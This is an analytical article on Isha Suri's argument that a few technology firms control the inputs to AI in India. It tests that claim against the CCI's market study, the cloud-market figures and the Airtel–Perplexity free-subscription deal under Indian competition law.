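# Isha Suri on concentration in AI markets and competition policy in India

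## Isha Suri's work and the basics of Indian competition law

Isha Suri is an Indian lawyer and researcher who writes about competition in digital markets. Suri and several co-authors argue that a few technology firms, chiefly Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Meta (together "Big Tech"), control most of what a company needs to build an AI product and bring it to users, so Indian startups depend on them. In *How Concentration Kills Innovation*, Nayyar and Suri (2025) call it "unlikely that market forces alone" will displace the big platforms, and they want India to change how it enforces competition law.

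Suri worked on telecoms before turning to AI. Suri's signed posts for the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian research organisation, between October 2022 and February 2024 deal with radio spectrum and the government's telecommunications bills. By January 2024 Suri was research lead there, according to the endnote of an *Indian Express* article reprinted on CIS's *Telecom Blog*.

Suri's fellowship on AI and market power followed in November 2024. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Market Power*, the fund backed eight teams, 14 people in all, to investigate how large US firms dominate digital infrastructure. Applicants could ask for up to $70,000. The fund's *Call for proposals* (2024) described the tech giants as poised for an even more powerful role because of their first-mover advantage. The funder had therefore taken a position before the fellows began their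 research, which matters when weighing findings that agree with it. In August 2025, Suri's author note in the newspaper *Business Standard* mentioned the fellowship but no post at CIS.

The argument rests on four pieces of work, all of them joint:

- **May 2024, a consultation response.** Nayyar, Suri and Bedi (2024), in *Comments to the Draft Digital Competition Bill, 2024*, wrote as CIS researchers about a law for large digital firms that a government committee had proposed that March.
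- **April 2025, a discussion note.** Nayyar and Suri reviewed 419 Indian startups and then held an online round table with entrepreneurs, economists, policy professionals and funding consultants. Much of the note is a summary of what those participants said, and their opinions are not necessarily Suri's.
- **August 2025, a newspaper column.** Suri and Kathuria, in *How exclusive partnerships shape the AI landscape and competition*, examine a deal in which the telecom company Airtel gives its customers a free year of the AI search engine Perplexity. Rajat Kathuria is an economics professor and dean at Shiv Nadar University.
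- **The fellowship project.** With Shyam Krishnakumar and Titiksha Vashist, Suri is exploring whether shared public digital systems could offer an alternative to the big cloud companies. Franz, in *How our AI & Market Power Fellows are fighting back*, describes the project in a single sentence.

Abhineet Nayyar, Suri's most frequent co-author, has kept writing about the same questions alone. In April 2026 Nayyar published an article on the website ProMarket about a market study of AI by the Competition Commission of India (CCI), the national competition authority. The India Forum published a longer version in May, *The Case for Digital Competition Law in India* (2026). Nayyar thanks Suri for feedback in both, but the arguments are Nayyar's.

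### The AI supply chain

An AI product depends on several other products, most of which its maker has to rent. This would be true for a small company in Pune that wants to sell a tutoring app to school pupils.

The bottom layer is chips. AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Nvidia holds 88% of the GPU market, according to the CCI study that Nayyar cites. Instead of buying GPUs, the Pune company will probably rent time on them from a cloud provider, a firm that owns data centres and sells access to them over the internet.

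Kumar (2025), in *Competition Concerns in Cloud Services Market and Application of Indian Competition Law*, a paper for the consumer group CUTS International, divides cloud services into three layers: bare servers and storage, tools for building and running software, and finished software. India has more than 30 cloud providers, but Kumar reports that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together hold about 65% of the market. That figure is best read as a rough estimate, because it dates from 2022 and comes from an article on a company's website. The CCI's study gives nearly the same figure for compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that AI models run on. Kumar also warns that the Indian market for bare servers may be less concentrated than similar markets abroad, and that policymakers need Indian data on each layer before they decide anything.

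The Pune company might pick one of the big three for ordinary commercial reasons, without being forced to. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that startups and researchers in India prefer these "hyperscalers" for their plug-and-play services, customer support and global presence.

Next the company needs data (exam papers, textbook exercises, pupils' answers) and a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose AI model on which other products run. SCC Online's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* explains that building one takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, along with scarce expertise. The company will instead use a foreign firm's model. Each time a pupil types a question, the app sends it to that model and pays a small fee for the answer. According to CCI figures that Nayyar reproduces, about two thirds of Indian AI startups develop applications, and only 3% work on foundation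 models. Perplexity is in a similar position on a larger scale. Suri and Kathuria point out that its search engine relies on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The app is the only layer that the company makes. To reach pupils' phones, it needs an app store, which in India nearly always means Google Play. Google Play has over 95% of the app market, according to Nayyar, Suri and Bedi. Google sets the store's payment rules, and early in 2024 it removed more than 200 Indian apps that had not met its updated rules, then partly reversed the decision.

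Some companies operate at more than one layer. Google rents out cloud capacity, builds foundation models and runs the app store, so the Pune company could pay Google at three layers and compete with a Google product at a fourth. A December 2025 white paper from India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser likewise describes computing power, data and models as controlled by "a handful of global firms", so the basic diagnosis is not unique to Suri's circle. However, the proposal in the white paper's excerpt, to treat these inputs as shared resources, concerns access more than competition law.

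### Network effects and lock-in

Two economic ideas carry most of the weight in the claim that markets will not correct themselves.

The first is the network effect, which Suri and Kathuria define as a service gaining value as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, becomes more useful to its existing users with each person who joins. Nayyar and colleagues call this a direct network effect and contrast it with the indirect kind, where growth in one group of users attracts a different group. On YouTube, more viewers attract more creators, whose videos attract more viewers, and the larger audience attracts advertisers.

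Cloud computing also has an indirect network effect, though a less visible one. Kumar explains that software makers write their products for the clouds with the most customers, and customers then choose those clouds because the software is there. A similar effect exists in chips. Nvidia bundles its GPUs with CUDA, a programming platform that works only with Nvidia's hardware, and Nayyar notes that programmers have made it a de facto standard. When such effects are strong, a market may "tip", which Bhandari (2024), a fellow at the think tank Carnegie India, describes as the point where only a few players are left.

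A customer is locked in when switching suppliers is so expensive or difficult that it stays even though it would prefer another. Suppose the Pune company has kept two years of pupils' records with one cloud provider and built its software around that provider's tools. If a rival offered a lower price, the company would have to rewrite part of the app to switch, and perhaps pay an "egress fee", a charge for moving data out. It may also have promised the current provider that it would spend a set amount in exchange for a discount. Indian startups told Carnegie researchers that they find it hard to move data between clouds as their needs change.

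The pessimistic conclusion depends on both network effects and lock-in. Network effects favour whichever service is growing, and a newcomer can be that service if users are free to try it. With lock-in as well, the newcomer has to offer enough to cover users' switching costs before it has the user base that would make it attractive. How high those costs are for Indian AI companies is an empirical question, and describing digital markets as "winner-takes-all" does not settle it. Practices that create lock-in can also help startups. Kumar accepts that free cloud credits, which draw young companies to a provider, lower their initial costs and let them experiment.

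### What the Competition Act allows the CCI to do

The Competition Act, 2002 gives the Competition Commission of India (CCI) power over anti-competitive agreements, abuse of dominance, and mergers and acquisitions. The CCI can also promote competition through non-binding advocacy. An investigative arm under a Director General gathers evidence. The usual test of harm is an "appreciable adverse effect on competition" in India. NLIU CBCL's *Competition Law*, a student law blog, traces this phrase to the Act's basic purpose.

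Competitors who agree to fix prices are the standard example of an anti-competitive agreement. A contract between a supplier and its customer can also violate the Act, for example if a cloud provider made the Pune company promise to use no other cloud and this harmed competition. The CCI would not have to prove that the provider was dominant.

The CCI can act earlier under its merger power. Companies must notify it of deals above certain sizes, and it can block them or attach conditions. An important deal may still escape review if the target is small by the measure used. Nayyar and Suri cite Facebook's 2014 purchase of WhatsApp as an acquisition that escaped antitrust scrutiny.

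Kumar expects most complaints about cloud providers to fall under abuse of dominance, which the CCI assesses in three steps. It must first define the "relevant market", meaning the products and the area within which suppliers compete for the same customers. It then asks whether the firm is dominant in that market, meaning strong enough to act independently of competitive forces or to affect competitors or consumers in its favour. If it is, the CCI asks whether the firm has abused that position.

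The Act does not prohibit being large. If a small cloud firm imposes bad terms, its customers can go elsewhere and the firm loses business. The same terms from a supplier that customers cannot avoid may shut out rivals. The requirement to prove dominance is meant to distinguish these cases.

Google's Android case followed this sequence. In October 2022 the CCI treated app stores for Android phones as a market, found Google dominant in it, and concluded that Google had used this position to protect its search engine. It fined Google about 1,338 crore rupees (roughly $160 million). Excluding Apple's app store from the market probably mattered less in India than it would have elsewhere, because Google has over 95% of the whole app market there.

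The market for cloud services would be harder to define. Most cloud providers told Britain's competition authority that bare servers and software tools were one market, but the authority treated them as two in its inquiry. A company's own server room may also compete with the cloud for storing data. The wider the market, the less likely it is that any firm in it is dominant, so the definition can decide a case before anyone discusses the firm's conduct. The CCI cannot safely settle the definition without field research. In 2019 CUTS ran a field study of ride-hailing around Delhi, testing whether customers would switch if the price rose by a small but significant amount. It arrived at a different relevant market from the one the CCI had used in a ride-hailing case in the same region.

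The three firms that share the 65% hold less than 22% each on average. Market share is not the only test of dominance, but a startup that feels constrained by three similar suppliers may be unable to show that any one of them is dominant. Some participants in the CIS round table wanted Indian law to recognise "collective abuse of dominance", which could cover such a case.

### Acting after the conduct or before it

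The CCI's action against Google was ex-post enforcement, in which the authority investigates a firm after it has acted and penalises it if abuse is proved. The firm can then appeal. Google took the Android case to the Supreme Court in 2023, and the appeal was still pending when Nayyar, Suri and Bedi wrote in May 2024. They agree with the government's committee that this procedure is too slow for digital markets. Nayyar explains why more fully in the 2026 articles. By the time an investigation ends, the market has largely consolidated, and a fine has little effect on a firm whose rivals have already gone.

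Ex-ante regulation reverses the order by designating certain large firms in advance, usually by size and reach, and giving them a list of duties. If one of the duties were to let app developers use other payment systems, the regulator would need to show only that a designated app store had refused. It would not have to define a market or prove dominance and abuse each time. The European Union's Digital Markets Act works this way, and India's draft Digital Competition Bill largely follows it. The government had not introduced the bill in Parliament by May 2026.

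Indian officials have argued over this for years. Carnegie India's *Assessing the Need for a New Draft Digital Competition Bill* (2025), research that Google India and Amazon Seller Services helped fund, counts three committee reports since 2019, each with different recommendations. Ex-ante rules are fast because they skip part of the inquiry into whether a practice did harm in the particular case, but a company's defence sometimes depends on that inquiry. Bhandari proposed examining the disputed practices one at a time for "countervailing and redeeming features". Cloud credits are an obvious candidate for such an examination. A rule against them might protect the Pune company from lock-in in its third year, but it might also leave the company without enough money for servers when it starts out.

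## How a few firms come to control the inputs to AI

Nayyar and Suri make their own case in the opening pages of the 2025 note, before they turn to what the round-table participants told them. They do not number their steps, but the argument has four:

1. The early digital platforms grew fast because of network effects, and markets such as search, social media and app stores ended up with one or two big firms each.
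2. The same firms own the cloud services, and control much of the investment money, that AI companies need.
3. They use both to steer what new companies build and to keep those companies dependent on them.
4. AI therefore extends the position they already had, and market forces alone are unlikely to undo it.

Premise 1 is mostly a matter of history, though networks can also collapse. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that users quickly left MySpace for Facebook, and that TikTok grew despite Facebook's enormous user base.

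Premise 2 is too broad. Nayyar and Suri use "hyperscalers" for Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Meta, but only three of the five lead the Indian cloud market. Nvidia is not among the five and did not start as a consumer platform, yet it has a bigger share of its layer than any of them has of the cloud. In their joint findings, published by the European AI & Society Fund, the eight fellowship teams name only Microsoft, Amazon and Google as controlling the cloud layer, a narrower claim that is easier to defend.

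Premise 3 does most of the work, because owning an input is not the same as using it to steer other companies.

### Credits, venture funds, partnerships and data

Nayyar and Suri argue that cloud credits direct startups and researchers towards choices such as building applications on models that Big Tech owns. If the tutoring company in Pune can spend its credits on the provider's models as well as its servers, it may end up depending on that provider for both.

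Giving credits away makes commercial sense even if it shuts nobody out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider gives ten startups $50,000 of credit each, and that serving each one costs it only $20,000 because some servers would have stood idle. If nine of the startups fail and the tenth becomes a customer paying $500,000 a year, half of it profit, the provider recovers the $200,000 it spent within ten months. A regulator can therefore learn little about whether credits harm competition from the fact that they exist. It would want to know how many recipients later tried to leave, and what stopped them.

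Corporate venture funds, through which large companies buy shares in young ones, work less directly. Nayyar and Suri write that Big Tech's funds influence which innovations get money, and that outside investors then also back startups that suit Big Tech. This is plausible because a venture investor profits when somebody buys the startup or pays more for its shares in a later round. If the most likely buyer is Google, a product that fits into Google's business looks like a safer investment than one that competes with it. Economists call the area that investors avoid for this reason a "kill zone".

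The evidence for India is thin, though. The study of corporate venture capital that the note links to is about Canadian startups. Some round-table participants also attributed the lack of challengers to Indian investors, who they said are reluctant to fund projects as expensive and slow as infrastructure or large language models. In that case, India would lack challengers even if Big Tech had no venture funds.

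Big technology firms and AI startups enter partnerships and minority-stake deals because each side has something the other lacks. Martens (2024), a senior fellow at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argued that rising training costs forced startups to work with big technology firms to get computing capacity and users, even as their models competed. According to AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, Microsoft's deal with OpenAI committed OpenAI to spending billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and gave Microsoft a share of OpenAI's future revenue. Some of Microsoft's investment therefore comes back as sales. Microsoft got these terms without buying OpenAI, which is one reason such deals are hard to address under merger law.

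Round-table participants worried most about deals in which a startup shares data in return for infrastructure. They thought such a deal could help the startup at first but leave it over-dependent later, especially if exclusive data was its main advantage over local rivals. The Pune company's advantage might be two years of pupils' wrong answers in Marathi. Once a partner has trained a model on those answers, the company cannot reverse that by ending the deal. The participants were warning about a future risk, and the note names no startup that has been harmed this way.

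Nayyar and Suri cite a 2024 finding by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) as evidence of how far these ties reach. The CMA found over 90 partnerships and strategic investments in the market for foundation models involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. That number is now old, and small deals count the same as huge ones.

According to the CCI, the CMA also began investigating one such partnership, between Google and Anthropic, in July 2024. Startups have a reason to keep signing such deals, because few could build data centres on the same scale as the largest technology firms. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data to April 2026, puts the capital spending of the five largest US technology firms at $400 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

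### Two meanings of "reverse killer acquisition"

In a killer acquisition, a large firm buys a possible rival and shuts down its product. In a reverse killer acquisition, as the term is usually defined, the buyer ends its own project instead. For example, a cloud company developing a Hindi speech model might buy or license a startup's model and drop its own, so customers have one model when they might have had two.

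The note uses the term more loosely. According to its summary of the round table, Big Tech firms acquire technologies "to leapfrog the arc of innovation" and outmanoeuvre possible challengers. In this usage, the harm is that the buyer gets ahead, whether or not it would have built anything itself. This usage would cover nearly any purchase of useful technology, including one that helps a weak competitor catch up with a strong one.

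The choice of definition changes what an investigator has to look for. Under the standard definition, the evidence is an abandoned project or an abandoned plan to start one, which internal documents might reveal. The looser definition has no such test. Malik, Jain and colleagues are more careful and call AI partnerships "reminiscent of" reverse killer acquisitions in *AI Markets and Competition in India*, a study from the Indian think tank ICRIER. The internet company Prosus funded the research.

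### What the CCI's figures measure

The Competition Commission of India (CCI) published its market study of AI in October 2025. The Management Development Institute, a business school in Gurgaon, conducted the study using commercial databases, surveys, interviews and group discussions. The 106 respondents were 50 AI developers, startups and researchers; 30 companies that use AI; 11 competition experts; and 15 others, including suppliers and investors. The CCI takes no responsibility for the accuracy of the data.

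Three of the study's figures don't quite measure concentration in Indian AI, though people often quote them as evidence of it. The table includes a fourth figure, from Malik and colleagues, for comparison.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 88% | GPUs worldwide, early 2024 | CCI; Malik and colleagues |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google, 65% | Cloud services of all kinds in India, 2024 | CCI |
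| Three largest cloud providers, 87% | Cloud infrastructure (servers and storage) in India, 2023 | Malik and colleagues |
| Foundation-model builders, 3% | Core work of the startups surveyed | CCI |

The Nvidia figure in both studies comes from an article on the technology website XDA Developers. It is a global share, and neither study specifies whether it excludes graphics cards for gaming computers. A global share is relevant to Indian companies because they depend on the world market for AI chips, but it cannot show that India has a separate chip market that Nvidia dominates.

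The 65% is the sum of 32.6% for Amazon, 20.8% for Microsoft and 11.5% for Google. It covers cloud services in general, including uses unrelated to AI, such as a bank storing old records. For servers and storage alone, the share is 87%, compared with about 69% for hyperscalers worldwide. This is evidence against Kumar's suggestion that the Indian market for bare servers might be less concentrated than similar markets abroad. The argument is about the GPU capacity that an Indian startup can rent, which neither figure measures separately.

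The 3% figure is the least reliable. That part of the survey covered at most 50 firms, so 3% amounts to a single company, whereas Malik and colleagues name at least three Indian organisations with their own foundation models: Sarvam AI, Krutrim and Tech Mahindra. The finding that about two thirds of the startups build applications is more reliable, and it is consistent with an industry estimate in both studies that around 80% of Indian language models are built on existing foundation models.

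The survey answers are more useful than the headline shares. Asked about barriers to entry, 68% of startups named the availability of data, and 61% each named the cost of cloud services and the supply of talent. Only 29% named access to cloud services, so the complaint about cloud services is mainly about price, which can be high because of market power or a shortage of chips. On funding, 83% had put in their own money, and 63% said the next round was rarely or not easily available. That supports the round-table participants who blamed scarce capital, although a startup with no other offers is also more likely to accept a technology giant's terms.

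When the researchers asked startups which competition problems AI might cause, 37% chose collusion through algorithms, 7% entrenched dominance and 5% exclusionary practices. This result fits poorly with Nayyar and Suri's argument, but it reflects the perceptions of a small sample, and startups may not recognise exclusion when they face it. The CCI's own view is closer to Nayyar and Suri's. It describes an imbalance of bargaining power between startups and hyperscalers and adds that, depending on the contract, startups' data often flows back to the incumbents.

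### The case that AI markets are competitive

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research centre, rejects most of this argument. In comments to Japan's competition authority, ICLE (2024) disputed that data network effects protect incumbents, that the platforms of the 2000s can extend their power into generative AI, or that partnerships will shield them from competition. ICLE's later article *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* finds that durable market power and demonstrable harm are still "elusive" after several years of investigations. Another later article, *India's Calm in the AI of the Storm*, praises the CCI for studying the industry before regulating it.

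Goldstein and Salib give the more detailed economic argument, based on the power law that relates computing power to capability. Under this law, each further gain in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before. If a model's error were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 (an exponent chosen for illustration), a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an error only about 12% higher, since 10 to the power 0.05 is about 1.12. Improving algorithms also keep lowering the cost of repeating what the leader did six months ago. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose V3 model caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o at a fraction of the cost.

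They also think that user data matters less than it did. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment that can check its answers. Engineers build these environments, so a company can have good ones without a billion users. *The State of Competition in the AI Stack*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, summarises a discussion in which participants said that AI models have weaker network effects than Google Search had and that each answer costs money to produce.

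This seriously challenges premise 1 as a guide to AI, but the challenge may not last. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an article in the newsletter Interconnects, raises the possibility that closed labs will pull ahead by training directly on their users' feedback, which would make a large user base an advantage again.

The bigger limit, which Goldstein and Salib state themselves, is that their essay covers only general-purpose models. It sets aside chips, cloud computing and the effects of one firm owning several layers. Premise 2 is about those things, so Nayyar and Suri could be right about the cloud even if Goldstein and Salib are right about models.

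### Models and compute in 2026

For models, the evidence favours the critics. Between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD, the number of companies developing language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 to 47, and its quality-adjusted price index for these models fell by nearly 80%. The OECD also finds that the number of developers offering the best available performance at a given price has risen from two to eight in three years. The eight include newcomers as well as Big Tech, and developers typically stay in the group for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, and nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China. Indian customers have more suppliers to choose from, but most are foreign.

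Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put further pressure on prices. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and shows the gap shrinking from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. The best open model in that comparison, GLM-5.2, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

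*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones but by eight to ten months on those whose questions are private. The public results may understate the gap, because developers can tune their systems to tests they have seen. Even a ten-month lag would matter little to the Pune company, since the best model from ten months ago can probably mark algebra homework, but it would matter far more to a firm selling the most capable coding agent.

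Many open models are available, but Interconnects describes adoption as heavily concentrated on a few developers. The CCI's finding that 76% of startups build with open-source technology is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the study's examples include programming tools from Google and Meta.

The critics have less evidence at the lower layers of the AI supply chain. CCIA, a trade association for the technology industry, calls chips highly competitive, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's share of around 90%. Nvidia does have challengers, but Malik and colleagues say they include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, each of which is designing chips for its own data centres. If they succeed, Nvidia will lose some of its power, but the three cloud firms will own another layer.

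When Küsters and Kullas reassessed the European market in January 2026, they still found compute "the most significant bottleneck", despite the sharp rise in the use of open models (*Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*). Indian startups raised similar concerns with the CCI's researchers, with 59% naming the high cost of computing facilities as a barrier to entry and 34% naming access to computing hardware. The OECD adds that energy shocks and supply-chain disruptions may favour the few firms that own their infrastructure, because they can cope with rising costs better than smaller rivals.

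None of this proves that cloud firms are abusing their position. Prices also rise when demand exceeds supply, so three cloud providers could compete hard during a shortage and still charge high prices. The OECD similarly says that whether concentration in chips and cloud harms competition depends on how the firms behave, which needs further analysis.

Models are now clearly more contestable than compute, so premise 4 is half right. OpenAI and Anthropic are new companies, and challengers keep arriving, so the old platforms have not simply taken over the model market. But nearly all of these newer companies need chips and data centres on a scale that few firms can supply, and the biggest suppliers include the three cloud companies that Nayyar and Suri were worried about.

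Open weights give a customer some protection. The Pune company could take a downloaded model to any provider with suitable GPUs, including Indian ones such as NeevCloud and JarvisLabsAI, which the CCI's study mentions. But it would still have to rent the GPUs, so a cloud firm may gain from giving models away to people who need servers to run them.

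## What concentration means for Indian startups and consumers

In their own review of 419 Indian startups, presented to the 2025 round table, Nayyar and Suri found that over 87%, or at least 365, depended on one or more Big Tech intermediaries. Only 5%, or about 21, were multi-sided platforms, which serve two groups of customers, as Google serves advertisers and people who search.

They also found that startups with earlier funding were about 60% more likely than the rest to raise another round. The note does not give the baseline rate, so we can't tell how large the difference is in absolute terms. As a hypothetical example, if 20% of startups without earlier funding raised money, 32% of those with it would, a gap of 12 percentage points. If the baseline were 5%, the rate for those with earlier funding would be 8%, a gap of three points.

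### What the 419 startups can show

The sample seems to come from *Shark Tank India*, a television show in which founders ask a panel of investors for money. The Centre for Internet & Society describes the research on its event page as an analysis of three seasons of the show. Producers choose the contestants, and a snack brand probably makes better television than a company writing software for data centres. The 87% figure therefore applies only to these 419 companies and can't be generalised to Indian startups, let alone to those working on AI.

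The note also never defines dependence. A cosmetics maker that advertises on Instagram, a clothing label that sells through Amazon and an app that stores all its records on Google's cloud might each count as one dependent startup, though losing the supplier would hurt them to very different degrees. The missing definition is the bigger problem for the argument about AI, because the cosmetics maker may never rent a GPU or pay for a foundation model. Nayyar and Suri say that companies that rely on apps or advertising have especially weak bargaining positions, which suggests that much of the dependence they counted was of that kind.

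The 5% figure is even harder to interpret. Nayyar and Suri use it to ask why nobody challenges Big Tech directly, but a challenger doesn't have to be a multi-sided platform. A company that sells access to its own foundation model would compete with Google, even though it may charge only its users and so be one-sided.

They call the analysis preliminary. *India's Data Centre Boom Leaves Startups And MSMEs Behind* (2026), an August opinion piece in The Core by the corporate adviser Dev Chandrasekhar, deals more directly with the inputs that matter for AI. Chandrasekhar writes, without citing a survey, that Indian startups building software on large language models receive 90–95% of their bills in US dollars. Besides American servers and models, many use Supabase, a San Francisco company that handles log-ins and databases.

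Some of this dependence is on American suppliers generally, since Supabase is not Big Tech, and Indian competition law could do little about that. Chandrasekhar also names a partial alternative, the Delhi company E2E Networks, which rents Nvidia H100 chips for 249 rupees an hour. A startup that trains models for 200 hours a month could save 20,000 to 30,000 rupees by moving there, but its database, log-ins and the models it calls would stay with American firms.

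### How round-table participants explained it

The participants' explanations concerned Indian finance as much as Big Tech. They said that only a tiny share of private funding goes to deep technology, and that most of it goes to applications. Companies building foundation models or infrastructure tend to rely on government grants and foreign money, including partnerships with the large cloud firms. In their view, India lacks patient capital, meaning money from investors who will wait many years for a return.

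Participants also said that, since nobody can measure "innovativeness" directly, investors consider the size of the possible market and how close the technology is to being ready. They said investors judge creditworthiness by signs such as a founder's link to a highly ranked university, a government grant or an earlier funding round. This could account for the 60% gap without any help from Big Tech, since investors treat an earlier round as a recommendation and stronger companies are more likely to have had one.

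App stores were the participants' main example of unequal bargaining. A startup has no say over the store's revenue share or how it handles advertisements and in-app purchases. Participants added that Indian customers are sensitive to price, so a startup can't easily pass on higher costs.

Suppose the tutoring company in Pune charges 100 rupees a month and spends 80 rupees serving each pupil (all the numbers are invented). A 15% app store commission leaves it 5 rupees a pupil. At 30% it loses 10 rupees a pupil, and it would have to charge about 115 rupees to break even. A high commission threatens AI apps more than most apps because they also pay a model company for every answer. This is the most convincing part of the round table's account, since the mechanism is simple and Google's position in Indian app distribution is not in doubt. The number of startups that have failed this way is unknown.

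### Airtel's free year of Perplexity Pro

In their August 2025 column, Suri and Kathuria discuss consumers and Airtel's offer of a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of the search engine, which normally cost 17,000 rupees a year. They put the number of Airtel customers at 390 million, while Bharti Airtel's press release for the deal, *Airtel partners with Perplexity* (2025), gives 360 million. The deal helped Perplexity reach more people and gave Airtel's customers a reason to stay, which Inc42's *Airtel Rethinks Its Power Play With Perplexity Deal* calls a "retention lever".

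Suri and Kathuria argue that people tend to stick with preinstalled services, which economists call status-quo bias. The deal also gives both companies data about users, and network effects make a growing service harder for rivals to compete with. A telecom company that bundles one AI product can therefore act as a gatekeeper and influence which AI companies succeed, even though customers like the offer and pay nothing extra.

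The point about defaults doesn't fit this deal well, at least at the start, because Perplexity Pro did not come installed on anyone's phone. Customers had to open Airtel's app and claim it. Inertia matters more when the free year ends. Airtel and Perplexity later began asking for a payment card, so customers who forget to cancel start paying. Business Today's *From free for a year to card on file* (2026) describes the card requirement as a filter for serious subscribers.

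Suri and Kathuria write that Perplexity gets "vast troves of sensitive personal data". This is true in the sense that any search engine collects a lot of information from what people type into it, but the press release mentions no transfer of Airtel's own records to Perplexity. Such a transfer would be much more serious, because rivals could not get the same records. The network effect is weaker than in a messaging app, because one person's answers do not improve when a neighbour signs up unless Perplexity uses the neighbour's searches to improve the product.

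### Microsoft, Android TV and Free Basics

The column supports its argument with earlier cases of bundling. In 2004 the European Commission ruled against Microsoft for supplying Windows Media Player with Windows, and required it to offer a version of Windows without the player. In 2024 Microsoft offered to separate Teams, its chat and meeting software, from Office. Suri and Kathuria write that in India the CCI condemned Google's requirement that makers of Android TV devices install its whole set of apps.

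In all of these cases, a company with a very strong product attached a second product to it, and buyers could not easily take one without the other. Airtel, by contrast, is India's second-largest telecom company, with nearly 34% of the market by the column's figure, and its customers could ignore the offer. The Microsoft and Google cases show that a bundle can harm competition even when the extra product is free, but they don't show that Airtel's did.

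Free Basics is a closer match. About a decade ago, Facebook and the telecom company RCom gave people free access to a limited set of websites. Critics objected that the scheme raised barriers for small companies with little money. The telecom regulator, TRAI, then banned differential pricing of data, in which a telecom company makes some sites cheaper to reach than others. It found that a similar scheme, Airtel Zero, also broke the principle of net neutrality.

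Airtel's offer resembles Free Basics in that a telecom company helps choose which online service gets a price advantage. But the offer changed the price of a subscription rather than the price of data, as Free Basics did. Airtel did not announce cheaper data for using Perplexity than for using ChatGPT, so the net neutrality rule would probably not cover the offer.

### Was the deal exclusive, and is Perplexity a challenger?

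Suri and Kathuria overstate the case when they write that deals like Airtel's free Perplexity Pro offer are "by definition, exclusive". Airtel did call the offer exclusive to its customers, but that only limits who gets Perplexity Pro free. Airtel customers can still install ChatGPT or Gemini. AI companies can also make free offers without a telecom partner. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI would give a free year of ChatGPT Go to users in India who signed up.

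They also doubt that Perplexity could challenge Big Tech, because it depends on other companies' models and its investors include Nvidia and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The dependence is awkward, since OpenAI is both a supplier and a competitor. But Perplexity can buy from several model companies, and a firm can compete hard with Google in search without making its own model. Nvidia's investment also gives Perplexity money, which a challenger needs.

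Perplexity was small in India just before the deal, with 2.8 million downloads in the second quarter of 2025 compared with ChatGPT's 46.7 million, according to The Express Tribune's *Perplexity targets India in bid to rival OpenAI’s dominance*. After the announcement, it took first place in Apple's Indian app store, as Suri and Kathuria note, but The American Bazaar reported that ChatGPT stayed first on Google Play, which matters far more in India. Nikhil Pahwa, who founded the digital policy publication MediaNama, saw the deal as a way for Perplexity to stay "in the game" against better-known rivals, in comments published by Scroll.in.

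The column's two concerns therefore conflict. If Perplexity is too weak to threaten Google or OpenAI, a year of free subscriptions is unlikely to shut them out. If the deal did make Perplexity strong enough to threaten them, India would have gained a competitor in AI search.

Singh and Singh (2026), two law students, reach a similar view of the legal risk in *Material Influence in the Age of AI*. They call the bundle non-coercive and point to the Meru Cabs case, in which the CCI declined to act against exclusivity agreements involving Ola and Uber because drivers and passengers could use more than one platform. The comparison is good for now, but it would weaken if an AI assistant stored years of a user's conversations and files, since switching would then be much harder than opening another taxi app. The Carnegie Endowment noted in August 2025 that the CCI has no clear test for bundling,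 so the outcome of a case would also be hard to predict.

The CCI does not appear to have opened a case. Singh and Singh still discussed one as hypothetical in January 2026, six months after the launch. The CCI's chairperson has mentioned exclusive partnerships among the potential risks of concentration in AI, and said the commission would step in if companies used innovation to keep others out of a market.

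### What happened to the free offers

Google and OpenAI, both larger companies, soon made their own offers. Google supplied its AI Pro subscription through Reliance Jio, Airtel's bigger rival, and OpenAI made its offer directly to users.

| Free subscription | Start | Length | Who could claim it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro | July 2025 | 12 months | Airtel customers | Closed to new users in January 2026 |
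| Google AI Pro | October 2025 | 18 months | Jio customers on eligible plans | Closed to new users by mid-November 2026 |
| ChatGPT Go | November 2025 | 12 months | Users in India who signed up | Renews at 399 rupees a month unless cancelled |

The renewal price comes from Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Chouhan (2026) reports in *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users* that Jio now offers the design tool Canva instead of Google AI Pro. People who had already claimed Google AI Pro keep it for the full 18 months, but only while they stay on an unlimited 5G plan costing at least 349 rupees. That condition ties them to Jio more than to Google, because they can use any other AI product while they stay with Jio but lose a subscription worth about 35,100 rupees if they leave.

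Suri and Kathuria's argument applies better to the Jio offer than to the Airtel offer they wrote about, because Google already has a dominant app store and a search engine to protect, and Jio has more customers than Airtel. Even so, Jio switched to Canva after about a year, which looks more like a telecom company changing its free gifts than building a closed system.

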